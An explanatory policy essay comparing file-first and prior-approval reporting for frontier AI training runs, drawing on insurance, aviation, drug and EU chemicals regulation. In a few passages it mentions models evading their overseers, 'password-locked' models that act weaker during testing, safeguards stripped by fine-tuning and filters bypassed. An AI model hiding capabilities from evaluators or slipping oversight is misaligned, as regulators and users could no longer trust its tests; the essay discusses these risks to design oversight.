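# Reporting on frontier AI training runs and safety measures: acceptance on filing, prior approval and later verification

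## Reports on AI training and safety, and when they take effect

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents, at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Governments increasingly require the companies that build these models to report how much computation goes into training, what dangerous capabilities testing has found, what safeguards exist and what has gone wrong. The European Union has imposed such duties since August 2025. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the three states' laws by the think tank AEI.

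Officials can let such a report take effect when the company files it and check it later, or they can hold up training or release until someone in government has read and approved it. Which works better depends a good deal on what the reports contain and when in a model's life cycle companies file them.

### What a compute threshold counts

A model consists of a very large number of numerical values, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. During training, software feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the values to improve its output. A frontier training run does this at the largest scale anyone currently attempts. It usually starts with pre-training, a long pass over text, code and images. The developer then fine-tunes the model on selected examples and finally applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the values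 to favour whatever scored well.

Laws identify such runs by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations they use. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its theoretical peak speed. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 such chips running for half a year. Real runs need more because chips do not sustain their peak speed. The EU's threshold is 10^25, a tenth of California's, and EU law presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk".

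The case for counting operations is mostly practical. A company can estimate the figure at little cost before the run starts, a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design, and small developers automatically fall below the threshold. But it is a crude measure of danger. Heim and Koessler want it used only as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, with safeguards then chosen based on tests of the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as separate tools that cannot replace one another.

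The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula for training compute as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the seconds they run, H their peak speed and U the share of that peak they achieve. Suppose the developer of an imaginary model, Kestrel, plans to run 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the total is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. For a standard dense language model, the developer can also estimate the total at roughly six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). If Kestrel has 600 billion parameters and trains on 38 trillion tokens, this also gives about 1.4 × 10^26, and an auditor can compare the two results. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% either way, which for Kestrel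 means a range from just under 10^26 to about 1.8 × 10^26. An error of that size makes no difference under the EU's rules, but it could decide whether California's law applies at all.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than multiplying them. Under the Commission's general rule, everything that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, including the private generation of synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. The total excludes safety tests, failed experiments that taught the researchers something, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs Kestrel learns to imitate.

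Reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to handle when counting training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out along with the rest of post-training, which usually came to around 1% of pre-training compute. The EU and California both include it. It can still be small relative to pre-training, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts it at 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model. But the same paper credits this stage with much of what makes recent models useful, including extended reasoning and the ability to act as agents, so a model can change a great deal while its compute total barely moves. The stage is also hard to measure. *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's hardware formula to its developers' own model and puts chip utilisation at 85% (±1.2) for continued pre-training, but at 35% (±16.5) for the first round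 of reinforcement learning.

The thresholds do not count inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing regime that ties a duty to inference, although using more of it is one known way to get frontier performance from a model below the threshold. The thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months, while the Commission had not committed to an update.

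### Where the reports fall in a model's life

Before training Kestrel, the developer books the hardware, assembles the data and forecasts what the model will be able to do. It can file a notice of the run at this stage. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what such a notice might include: start and end dates, expected compute, whether the data include biological sequences, the location of the computing cluster, the predicted capability level, and which outside teams will test the model and for how many weeks. The European notice contains much less. Within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25, the developer sends the Commission its compute estimate, to two significant figures, and the method it used. The Commission expects developers to make that estimate before the large run begins, so they can send the notice before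 training, but they need not wait for a reply.

By this time the company should also have a frontier AI framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework covers all the company's frontier models, including Kestrel. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and review it every year. It lets them publish first and holds them responsible for errors later. The law's text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

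After training, Kestrel is used for a while only inside the company, where it writes code and runs experiments. Outsiders see nothing of this stage, but thieves could already steal the weights, and the model could get around the people overseeing it. Internal-use risk summaries exist for this reason. In California, large developers send them to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

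The developer then releases Kestrel along with a model report, often published as a "system card", which covers Kestrel's capabilities, the risk assessments and their results. California requires this report before or at release. An incident report can be due at any stage, because the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, whether Kestrel is on public sale or still in internal use. In California the developer has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

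A report that was accurate at release can become outdated if the model changes. Six months on, the developer puts Kestrel through another round of reinforcement learning. California requires a new report if this makes Kestrel a "substantially modified" version, and leaves each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides what is substantial. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything the original developer does after the start of the large pre-training run belongs to the same model, and the developer must keep the existing documentation up to date. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a different company that modifies Kestrel becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For Kestrel that is over 4.5 × 10^25 operations, more than most companies could use on someone else's model.

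At every one of these points the developer holds the evidence. Belfield observes that a company planning a run already has all the information on his list, whereas governments not long ago learned of a powerful new model from the launch blog post. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect of that ignorance with early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose "foundation" models at all. The paper proposes that developers describe current and upcoming runs to governments, though not to competitors. Developers also have more expertise than governments. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, gives this as the background to California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and the state verifies their claims. Reporting can narrow the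 gap only as far as the developer's own knowledge goes, because a company cannot report capabilities that nobody has tested for, and new capabilities sometimes surprise the people who trained the model.

### Four timing rules

American insurance regulators face a similar choice about timing. For most kinds of policy, an insurer changing its prices must file the new rates with the state, but states differ on when it may start charging them. NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart from the association of state insurance regulators, shows each of the rules relevant here in use in at least one state.

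| Timing rule | When the activity may start | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the regulator says yes | Car insurance in California |
| Filing with a waiting period | A fixed time after filing, unless the regulator objects | Title insurance in California (it covers defects in a buyer's ownership of a house): 30 days |
| Filing at the moment of use | As soon as the report is in | Car and home insurance in Minnesota, under an optional fast procedure in which a company officer certifies that the filing is lawful |
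| Filing after use | At once, with the report to follow | Car insurance in Florida, if the insurer so chooses: the filing is due within 30 days, and the insurer returns any excess premium |

Insurance regulators use the term "file and use" both for filing with a waiting period and for filing at the moment of use. The insurer files a new price before charging it and doesn't need approval, but the department can disapprove the price later. Under "use and file", the insurer charges the new price first and files it afterward.

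These categories overlap in practice. Many prior-approval laws contain a "deemer", a clause under which a rate counts as approved if the department has not refused it within, say, 60 days. If the department is too busy to review a filing, the result is much the same as under a waiting period, except that the insurer can say its rate was approved. Some states also apply stricter rules when more is at stake. Kentucky lets insurers in competitive markets file a rate up to 15 days after they start using it, but requires prior approval for any revision that would change a customer's premium by more than 25% within a year. An AI law could similarly require filing for most models and approval for the few above a higher threshold.

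Existing AI reporting rules are mostly permissive. Developers file California's model report when they put the model into use, and they file internal-use summaries and incident reports after the activity described. The comparison with insurance fails for Florida's refund rule, because an insurer can return an overcharge but nobody can take back model weights once thieves have copied them. Much of the argument for requiring approval before training or release rests on harms that can't be undone.

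### What acceptance on filing settles

Under acceptance on filing, a developer meets its duty to report as soon as it files a complete report. At that point, no official has found that the contents are true or that the model is safe, and officials may not have read the report yet. Tax returns work this way. When the tax office's computer accepts an electronic return, the taxpayer has met the deadline, but the office can still audit the return later, demand more money and impose a fine.

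Kestrel's developer is in the same position on release day. California can no longer fine it for failing to publish a report, but can fine it for a materially false statement in the report. The fine can be up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt. Correction can also be milder than a fine, such as an amended report, a stronger safeguard or a restriction on who may use the model. The developer cannot honestly advertise Kestrel as cleared by the state.

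In European practice, "accept" refers to a reasoned decision on the merits, whereas acceptance on filing involves no such decision. A developer whose model crosses the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the developer is released from the extra duties. The duties continue until then, and the Commission can reverse its acceptance if the developer's information proves wrong.

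Later checking can aim at completeness, truth or adequacy, and a report may pass on one and fail on another.

Checking a report for completeness means comparing it with a list of required items. California's list includes the release date, supported languages, summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A clerk could do most of this check without access to the model. Redactions complicate it somewhat, because developers may black out trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

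Checking whether a report is true requires evidence. If a report claims that outside testers spent four weeks with Kestrel and could not get it to carry out a cyberattack, an auditor needs the contract, the test logs and perhaps the model itself. Some claims can be checked against others. As Belfield points out, a run's length, compute, dataset size and predicted capability should be in some proportion to one another, and a mismatch is a reason to ask questions. Claims about what a model cannot do are much harder to check because they depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget the testers used to bring out its abilities. The testers may accurately report that they could not get Kestrel to carry out a cyberattack, even if it could do so with better elicitation.

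A report can be complete and honest even if the safeguards it describes are inadequate. For example, Kestrel's report might truthfully disclose that the only protection against misuse is a filter that testers got past in an hour. To judge whether a safeguard is adequate, an auditor needs a standard. Insurance regulators have a loose one for rates. In Hawaii, for instance, the commissioner can demand a new filing if rates are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. California's AI law sets no such standard for safeguards. It requires large developers to describe how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, but the developers do the reviewing themselves.

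## Proposals to require approval before training or release

Under prior approval, a government agency would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and the developer would have to wait for the answer. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also asked the Senate for a licensing regime, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that would let officials audit applicants. *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy report that collects these statements, also sets out what a company would file at each stage and how officials would handle each filing.

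### Certification on the model of aircraft

The report describes a hypothetical new agency, the Federal AI Administration, inside the US Department of Energy, though an existing body could do the job. The process is modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A developer must pass four gates before release and needs the agency's approval at each one to move to the next phase.

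While engineers are still designing Kestrel, the imaginary model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, the developer reports how much compute it plans to use. Kestrel is above the threshold of 10^26 operations, so it enters certification. Most other projects are below the threshold and do not, though the agency could also require certification for a slightly smaller run or one with an unfamiliar architecture.

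The developer then applies for permission to train. Its application describes the architecture, training data and planned form of release, and gives the number of operations for each stage of training. It also lists Kestrel's predicted test scores at intermediate points, sets out the safety measures and names the data centres, which must be secure enough for a model of that value. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency staff checks the application, and training may start only when the board is satisfied.

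The main reason to require approval before training is that a model can be stolen before it is released. A trained model is in effect one computer file, and a thief who copies it is as well placed as if he had trained it himself. The report does allow for a first version of the regime that requires approval only before release, with approval before training added later, when models become more attractive to steal.

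A board that approves training has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper on how governments might regulate frontier models, says that capabilities are very difficult to predict and that even those of existing systems are uncertain. Scaling laws, which relate a model's average prediction error to its compute and data, give the broad trend but can miss a skill that appears suddenly. *Certified Safe* proposes giving each forecast a tolerance range and checking the forecast during the run. The developer would save copies of Kestrel at intervals and test them. If the scores fell outside the range, it would have to revise the forecast and perhaps tighten security. If Kestrel matched the best existing models a third of the way through, the board could stop the run. A developer would pay for security it didn't need if its forecast was too high, and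 risk a pause if it was too low.

This seems a reasonable way to decide how closely to guard and monitor a training run, but it gives the board much less basis for ruling that the finished model will be safe. The report also permits wide tolerance ranges for very novel models, so the check is loosest where surprises are most likely.

While Kestrel trains, the agency draws up a "certification basis", a list of requirements for the planned form of release, and the developer plans a test for each one. In aviation these requirements can be extremely exact. For instance, a twin-engined airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Nobody has a comparable list for AI. *Certified Safe* describes this as perhaps the most threatening problem for the scheme,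 because regulators may not think of a harm that has never happened. Kestrel could also meet every requirement and still be unsafe if small failures combine in a way no single test covers.

Writing such a list takes expertise that governments mostly lack. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles and close oversight, urgently building capacity, and making the rules more specific over time. *Certified Safe* also leans towards principles for the early years. But an approval agency has to say yes or no. If the standard is only that a model be "safe and secure", an official with less information than the applicant will find a refusal hard to defend.

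Staffing would be a problem too. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, and only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in American government. According to the report, a smaller staff should be enough, since few projects would be under way at once and academics could help as consultants. Trusted developers could also run some of the automated tests, but then the companies under review would be doing part of the checking themselves.

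After training, the developer runs the planned tests and sends in results as they arrive. Agency staff have full access to the model, including its weights. They watch some of the tests and repeat a sample, ideally without telling the developer which ones. The testers should use every elicitation method that will be available to users after release. If the developer intends to publish Kestrel's weights, the testers must also try fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

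If Kestrel fails a requirement, the developer can alter the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or request permission for a narrower release. Approval takes the form of a "model deployment card" that lists the permitted conditions of use. Any other use is illegal, including use inside the company. After approval, the agency inspects the company, collects incident reports and helps to retest the model as elicitation improves, and it can suspend or revoke the certificate. This scheme therefore also relies on audit and correction after release, but requires approvals first.

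### Undeclared training and undeclared use

A company might try to avoid these requirements by not declaring the run. *Certified Safe* argues that such a run would be hard to hide, because only a few data centres can train a model of this size. A federal executive order then in force required their operators to report each large cluster's location and computing power. Cloud providers could check their customers' identities, as banks do. The agency could also license jobs close to the threshold, to stop developers from splitting a run between providers. It could audit large data centres at random.

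Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a further check in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

These methods work only as long as dangerous models need large amounts of hardware. Projections cited in *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a model with the capabilities of a 10^26-operation run at over $150 million in 2024, but only $1 million by 2028, as chips and algorithms improve. The agency would then want to raise its threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also lower it to keep covering dangerous models. *Certified Safe* lists this conflict among the problems that still need a great deal of work.

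Undeclared use is harder to catch than undeclared training. On the day the supervised run ends, Kestrel's developer could secretly copy the model and let its own engineers use it. It could also show the agency one version and release another. Researchers have shown that a developer can "password-lock" a model, so that it imitates a weaker one until someone enters the password. Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road, and gave regulators technical-sounding excuses for the discrepancy. The regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee defied his supervisors and told them. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers.

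### From notice to approval by stages

Belfield proposes a more gradual path to approval. Companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run. As models became more capable, the notice would expand into a risk assessment completed before training, possibly as a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the expected capabilities, security arrangements and testing plans, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually, regulators might have to approve the run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

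Other duties would tighten in the same way. Companies would first tell the government how they protect a model's weights, and later have to meet a set standard. This would have been demanding when Belfield wrote, since he reports that no company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Notices about large data centres would be followed by anonymised usage reports and then inspections. For model releases, companies would start by sharing their own safety tests. Government institutes would later run independent tests, and regulators could eventually withhold permission until the developer did more testing, added safeguards or retrained the model.

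An advantage of this path is that regulators would have read several years of notices and risk assessments before they had to refuse one. They could compare the forecasts with how the models turned out, to see whether the forecasts are accurate enough to justify requiring approval before training. One risk is that dangerous capabilities arrive while the law still requires only a notice. Someone also has to decide when to move to the next stage, and companies that dislike that stage will have an incentive to argue that it is too soon. Governments may not follow the sequence; by 2026 the US government was reviewing some models before release.

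Belfield would secure compliance by making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part. He acknowledges that this depends on frontier training staying enormous and expensive. He thinks the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, removed the need for huge clusters. He also argues that a risk assessment wouldn't add much work, because companies already make one when they plan a run. That may be true of the paperwork, but companies would also have to spend time waiting for an answer.

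### What the comparison with drugs supports

People who favour approval often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose powers also grew in stages. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe. The FDA had only 60 days to refuse an application, so the law worked much like a waiting period. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days and gave the agency power over trials of effectiveness as well as safety. Today FDA reviewers take six to ten months to decide on an application, after clinical trials that can last a decade.

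In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether this would carry over to AI. *Certified Safe* quotes and answers their paper at length. In the passages it quotes, they see an advantage in the incentives. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company does more testing. Drug companies also earn more from new products than from old ones, so they have good reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application.

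*Certified Safe* extends this to AI, where a new model overtakes the best existing one every year and a developer can fall behind during a slow review of its next model. Boeing needs approval for new designs less often and may have felt less of this pressure, but it still covered up what it knew about unsafe systems while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX.

Carpenter and Ezell's doubts are mostly about evidence. *Certified Safe* reports their view that approval works when there are large samples and well-defined risks, which AI lacks. A drug reviewer can often estimate the chance of heart trouble from trials and decades of records, but no comparable data exist on how often a frontier model will help someone build a weapon. They also worry that regulators will base standards on the worst harm so far and overlook something worse, that companies might submit fraudulent test results, and that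 there could be too many developers to supervise.

Most of these doubts also apply to later audits, because auditors have the same immature tests. But an auditor working six months after release can also examine how people have used the model, which a reviewer before release cannot do. This seems a better argument against relying on approval alone than the general complaint that AI is poorly understood.

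Established companies might also capture the agency, bending it to their own interests through lobbying. Even without lobbying, they may benefit because regulators tend to decide faster and ask for less evidence when they know the applicant. Funding is another concern, since industry fees supplied $2.4 billion of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products in 2024. *Certified Safe* suggests similar fees for AI, with subsidies for small and new firms, and treats the burden on those firms as easy to solve. That looks optimistic, because a subsidy can pay for tests and lawyers but can't give a new company a record with the agency. Under acceptance on filing, the company could start work while it built that record.

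### Control before harm and penalties after it

Economists have long compared rules that control a risky activity in advance with liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards. Shavell (1983) argues in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

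For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know more than officials, which is a reason to let them decide and hold them responsible for the result. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after something goes wrong. But an AI-assisted epidemic could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and the threat of damages adds no deterrence beyond what a company can pay. The victims might also never find out which model the attacker used. Liability therefore looks adequate for ordinary faults but weak for catastrophes. This broadly agrees with Shavell, who concludes that society ought to directly regulate activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

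Acceptance on filing falls somewhere between the two. The state lets the activity begin, but it can punish a false report before anyone has been hurt. Whether that threat works is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that officials detect and punish a false report, F the penalty, and g what the company gains by lying. Lying doesn't pay if

p × F > g.

Suppose Kestrel's developer could release the model 30 days earlier by hiding a failed safety test, and each day is worth $2 million. The developer would gain $60 million. To deter this, the penalty must exceed $120 million if officials catch half of all false reports, or $1.2 billion if they catch one in 20. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation wouldn't be enough by itself even if officials caught every false report, unless a court counted one false report as more than 60 violations.

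Lawsuits and lost customers would add to the real penalty. Governments can also impose very large penalties. Boeing, for example, agreed in 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge over the 737 MAX. But a company can't lose more than it has, so beyond some point only better detection can strengthen deterrence. Prior approval also depends on detection, because a developer can win approval with false data.

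A law can also make it cheaper for a company to correct its own report than to stay silent. If the chance of detection is still one half and the penalty is $140 million, staying silent costs the company $70 million on average. A $65 million penalty for confessing is less than that, but still more than the $60 million the company gained. The reduced penalty has to exceed the gain. If it were $50 million, a company could lie, release early, confess and keep $10 million.

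### When approval is worth the delay

An illustrative formula can express the choice between approval and filing. None of the numbers below come from measurements.

Let q be the share of releases that are unsafe and h the harm each of them causes. Prior review catches a share s of the unsafe models and prevents all of their harm, which saves q·h·s per release on average. Under acceptance on filing, a later audit catches a share a, and correction then prevents a share r of the harm. The saving is q·h·a·r. Approval does better when

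q·h·(s − a·r) > cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals.

Suppose that 1% of releases are unsafe and each unsafe one causes $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million per release. If review before approval catches 60% of unsafe models, it prevents $60 million of that harm. If audits after filing catch half of them and correction prevents 40% of the harm in those cases, filing prevents $20 million. Approval prevents $40 million more harm than filing, but a 30-day delay at $2 million a day costs $60 million. Filing is therefore the better rule in this example, even if the agency never refuses a safe model.

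The result depends heavily on r. When a developer runs Kestrel on its own servers, it can add a filter, cut off some users or switch the model off. If it has published the weights, other people hold copies that it can't recall, and they can retrain them to remove the safeguards. An auditor may still find the fault, but too late to prevent the harm, so r falls to roughly zero. Theft of the weights has the same effect on a model the developer meant to keep private.

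| Harm per unsafe release | Share of harm that correction prevents (r) | Approval's advantage before delay | Cost of delay | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.4 | $40 million | $60 million | Filing |
| $10 billion | 0 (published weights) | $60 million | $60 million | Neither |
| $100 billion | 0.4 | $400 million | $60 million | Approval |
| $100 billion | 0 (published weights) | $600 million | $60 million | Approval |

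In the second row, approval and filing are equally good, and a single wrongful refusal in a long series of applications would make filing better. With r at 0.4, approval becomes worthwhile once the harm of an unsafe release exceeds $15 billion. A review of less than 20 days would also make approval worthwhile in the first row.

The cost of delay matters as much as the size of the harm. If each day of delay cost $20 million, 30 days would cost $600 million. Filing would then come out ahead in the third row too, and the two approaches would be equal in the fourth. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning tests during training and reviewing results as they come in. It still lists the effect on America's lead in AI among the deepest difficulties, in a field where no lead lasts longer than a year. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that onerous rules could drive companies to other countries.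 Review would then prevent less harm, because some dangerous models would never undergo it. The white paper counters that leaving development unregulated also has drawbacks, including a public backlash if something goes badly wrong.

The formula's simplifications don't all favour the same side. It treats approval and audit as alternatives, although a government could use both. If audits worked equally well on the unsafe models that review had missed, adding approval to an audit regime would save $48 million in the first row instead of $40 million, which is still less than the cost of delay. The formula also keeps q fixed, but a company may do more testing and bring forward fewer unsafe models if it expects a strict review or fears a large penalty after an audit.

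The least certain number is probably s, the share of unsafe models that reviewers would catch, because it depends on tests that are still immature. If s were only 0.2, approval would prevent no more harm than filing does when r is 0.4, so the delay would bring no benefit. Even a weak review could be worthwhile for a model with published weights, because $100 billion is at stake and the model can't be recalled. Catching just one unsafe release in ten would save $100 million, while the delay would cost $60 million, though the review would also have to avoid rejecting too many safe models.

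## European chemicals registration: accepted after a completeness check, audited later

The numbers in the formula for choosing between approval and filing are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI, but there is better evidence for chemicals. For well over a decade, the European Union has accepted companies' safety data first and audited them later, under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), usually called REACH. Both the regulator and German government scientists have counted the faults in the data. Especially hazardous substances can also need authorisation or face restrictions, but only ordinary registration resembles acceptance on filing.

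### What a company files and what the agency checks

A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier identifies the substance, describes its uses, gives guidance on safe handling and summarises studies of its physical properties, toxicity and environmental effects. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Companies that make the same substance normally file most of the safety data together, through a lead registrant.

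The data don't all have to come from tests on the substance itself. Partly to reduce animal testing, a company may use results from a chemically similar substance (read-across) or argue that it can leave a test out (waiving). For the more demanding studies required from 100 tonnes upward, a dossier can count as complete with only a proposal to do the test, not the result. ECHA then has to rule on the proposal, and for many of those filed by June 2018 it had until June 2022 to draft a decision.

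ECHA has three weeks to check that a registration contains every required item. At this stage it may not assess "the quality or the adequacy of any data or justifications submitted". If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it. If the company misses that deadline, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee. If the company hears no objection within the three weeks, it may start production. This is similar to what insurance regulators call filing with a waiting period, but ECHA can object only to missing items.

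Substances already on the market could stay there unregistered until a deadline in 2010, 2013 or 2018, depending mostly on tonnage. Companies submitted 20,723 dossiers for the first deadline, and by March 2011 ECHA had given registration numbers to 20,175 of them, or 97% (ECHA, 2011).

The completeness check was probably too easy to pass. The environmental law group ClientEarth argues in *Directions for the REACH revision* (2025) that ECHA had no meaningful completeness check in the early years. Companies could satisfy the software by typing something irrelevant into a required field. Food Packaging Forum (2016) reported that ECHA would start checking some entries by hand to stop this. ECHA's Board of Appeal had found that the agency had not properly checked whether one dossier was complete. In the first results reported by Food Packaging Forum, staff asked for improvements to 329 dossiers,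 20% of those they had checked by hand. After the companies updated them, 95% passed.

ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) explains that even the manual check only establishes that the data are present. In one case that ECHA later examined in full, a company had supplied studies of other substances and justified them only by stating that they were "structurally similar". ECHA rejected the data because a company using read-across must explain, with evidence, why the results should apply to its own substance. A completeness check can accept such an entry because the field isn't empty.

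### The later compliance check

After registration, ECHA may open any dossier for a compliance check. EU rules allow it to examine whether the data meet the requirements, whether the reasons for omitting a test hold up and whether the proposed safety measures are adequate. This review is much fuller than the completeness check, but the dossier contains summaries of studies, not the full laboratory reports. The compliance check is therefore better at finding missing or badly justified data than at catching a company that has misreported a real study.

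ECHA has 12 months from the start of a check to draft a decision. The company then has 30 days to comment, and national authorities have another 30 days to propose changes. The final decision lists the missing information and sets a deadline for supplying it, which the regulation requires only to be "adequate". ECHA then examines whatever the company sends. A company that doesn't want to supply the information can stop making the substance when it receives the draft. Its registration then lapses, and ECHA can usually ask for nothing more.

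A company can make this take much longer by contesting a decision. The chemical maker Polynt appealed against a follow-up decision from June 2020 about one dossier. ECHA's Board of Appeal dismissed the appeal in November 2021, and the General Court held its hearing in *Polynt v ECHA* in October 2023.

The law originally required ECHA to check at least 5% of the dossiers in each tonnage band. By the end of 2013, ECHA had completed 1,130 checks on dossiers above 100 tonnes from the first deadline, or 5.7% of the total, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. About 70% of these were targeted checks, which examine only part of a dossier. They can be as narrow as a standardised look at one or a few properties, picked out by software, according to ECHA's *What is Compliance Check?*. An audit quota doesn't guarantee much unless the law also specifies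 how thorough the audits must be.

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum share of dossiers checked for compliance to 20%, because a significant number were probably non-compliant. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to reach this target for substances above 100 tonnes, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest. It met the first deadline, having checked about 15,000 registrations by the end of 2023, including around 30% of those above 100 tonnes, according to National Law Review's *ECHA Checks More than 20 Percent of REACH Registration Dossiers for Compliance* (2024). Because companies can file jointly, the 301 checks ECHA carried out in 2023 covered more than 1,750 registrations.

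By law, ECHA gives priority in its audits to certain groups of dossiers, including those from companies that file their safety data separately from the other makers of the same substance. ECHA looked at 13 such dossiers in 2025 and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to ChemLinked's *ECHA updates REACH evaluation statistics in 2025*. The sample is small, but it suggests that the priority is sensible. Because of this priority, the failure rate is likely to be higher among audited dossiers than among all dossiers.

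### How many dossiers fail

In the round that ended in 2013, ECHA found 69% of the dossiers it evaluated non-compliant. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) reports that ECHA made 183 new checks in 2016 and sent 168 requests for more information, so roughly 91% of the dossiers did not meet the requirements.

Staff at the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency did a broader but shallower review, spending five months checking 1,932 dossiers from 2010 by hand, according to ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015). (A BfR press release gives the number of dossiers as 1,814.) All were for substances above 1,000 tonnes a year. The reviewers looked at seven "endpoints", which are properties a company must supply data on, such as toxicity to reproduction or degradability in the environment. They marked each entry compliant, non-compliant or, if they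 couldn't reach a conclusion, "complex".

| Check | What it covered | Non-compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHA, to end of 2013 | 1,130 checks above 100 tonnes, most of them partial | 69% of dossiers | – |
| ECHA, 2016 | 183 new checks | About 91% of dossiers | – |
| BfR and German Environment Agency, first results | 1,932 dossiers above 1,000 tonnes | 27% of dossiers on two or more requirements | 42% of dossiers |
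| BfR and German Environment Agency, 2018 | Substances above 1,000 tonnes | 32% | 37% |
| BfR and German Environment Agency, 2020 | Substances from 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 24% of endpoint entries on average | 31% of endpoint entries on average |

The first German results are in the German Environment Agency's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*, and the 2018 results are in the Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant*.

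The "complex" cases were one source of dispute, because the overall failure rate depends heavily on how they are resolved. In its reply to the first results, the German chemical industry association pointed out that the authorities still planned to analyse these cases until March 2016 (VCI, 2015). In 2018 the reviewers still had no conclusion for more than a third of the data in the highest tonnage band. ECHA did not contest the general finding. In a statement reproduced in CIRS's *REACH Data on Chemicals Needs to be Improved* (2018), it described the German conclusion as similar to its own conclusion that most of the dossiers it checks need better safety information.

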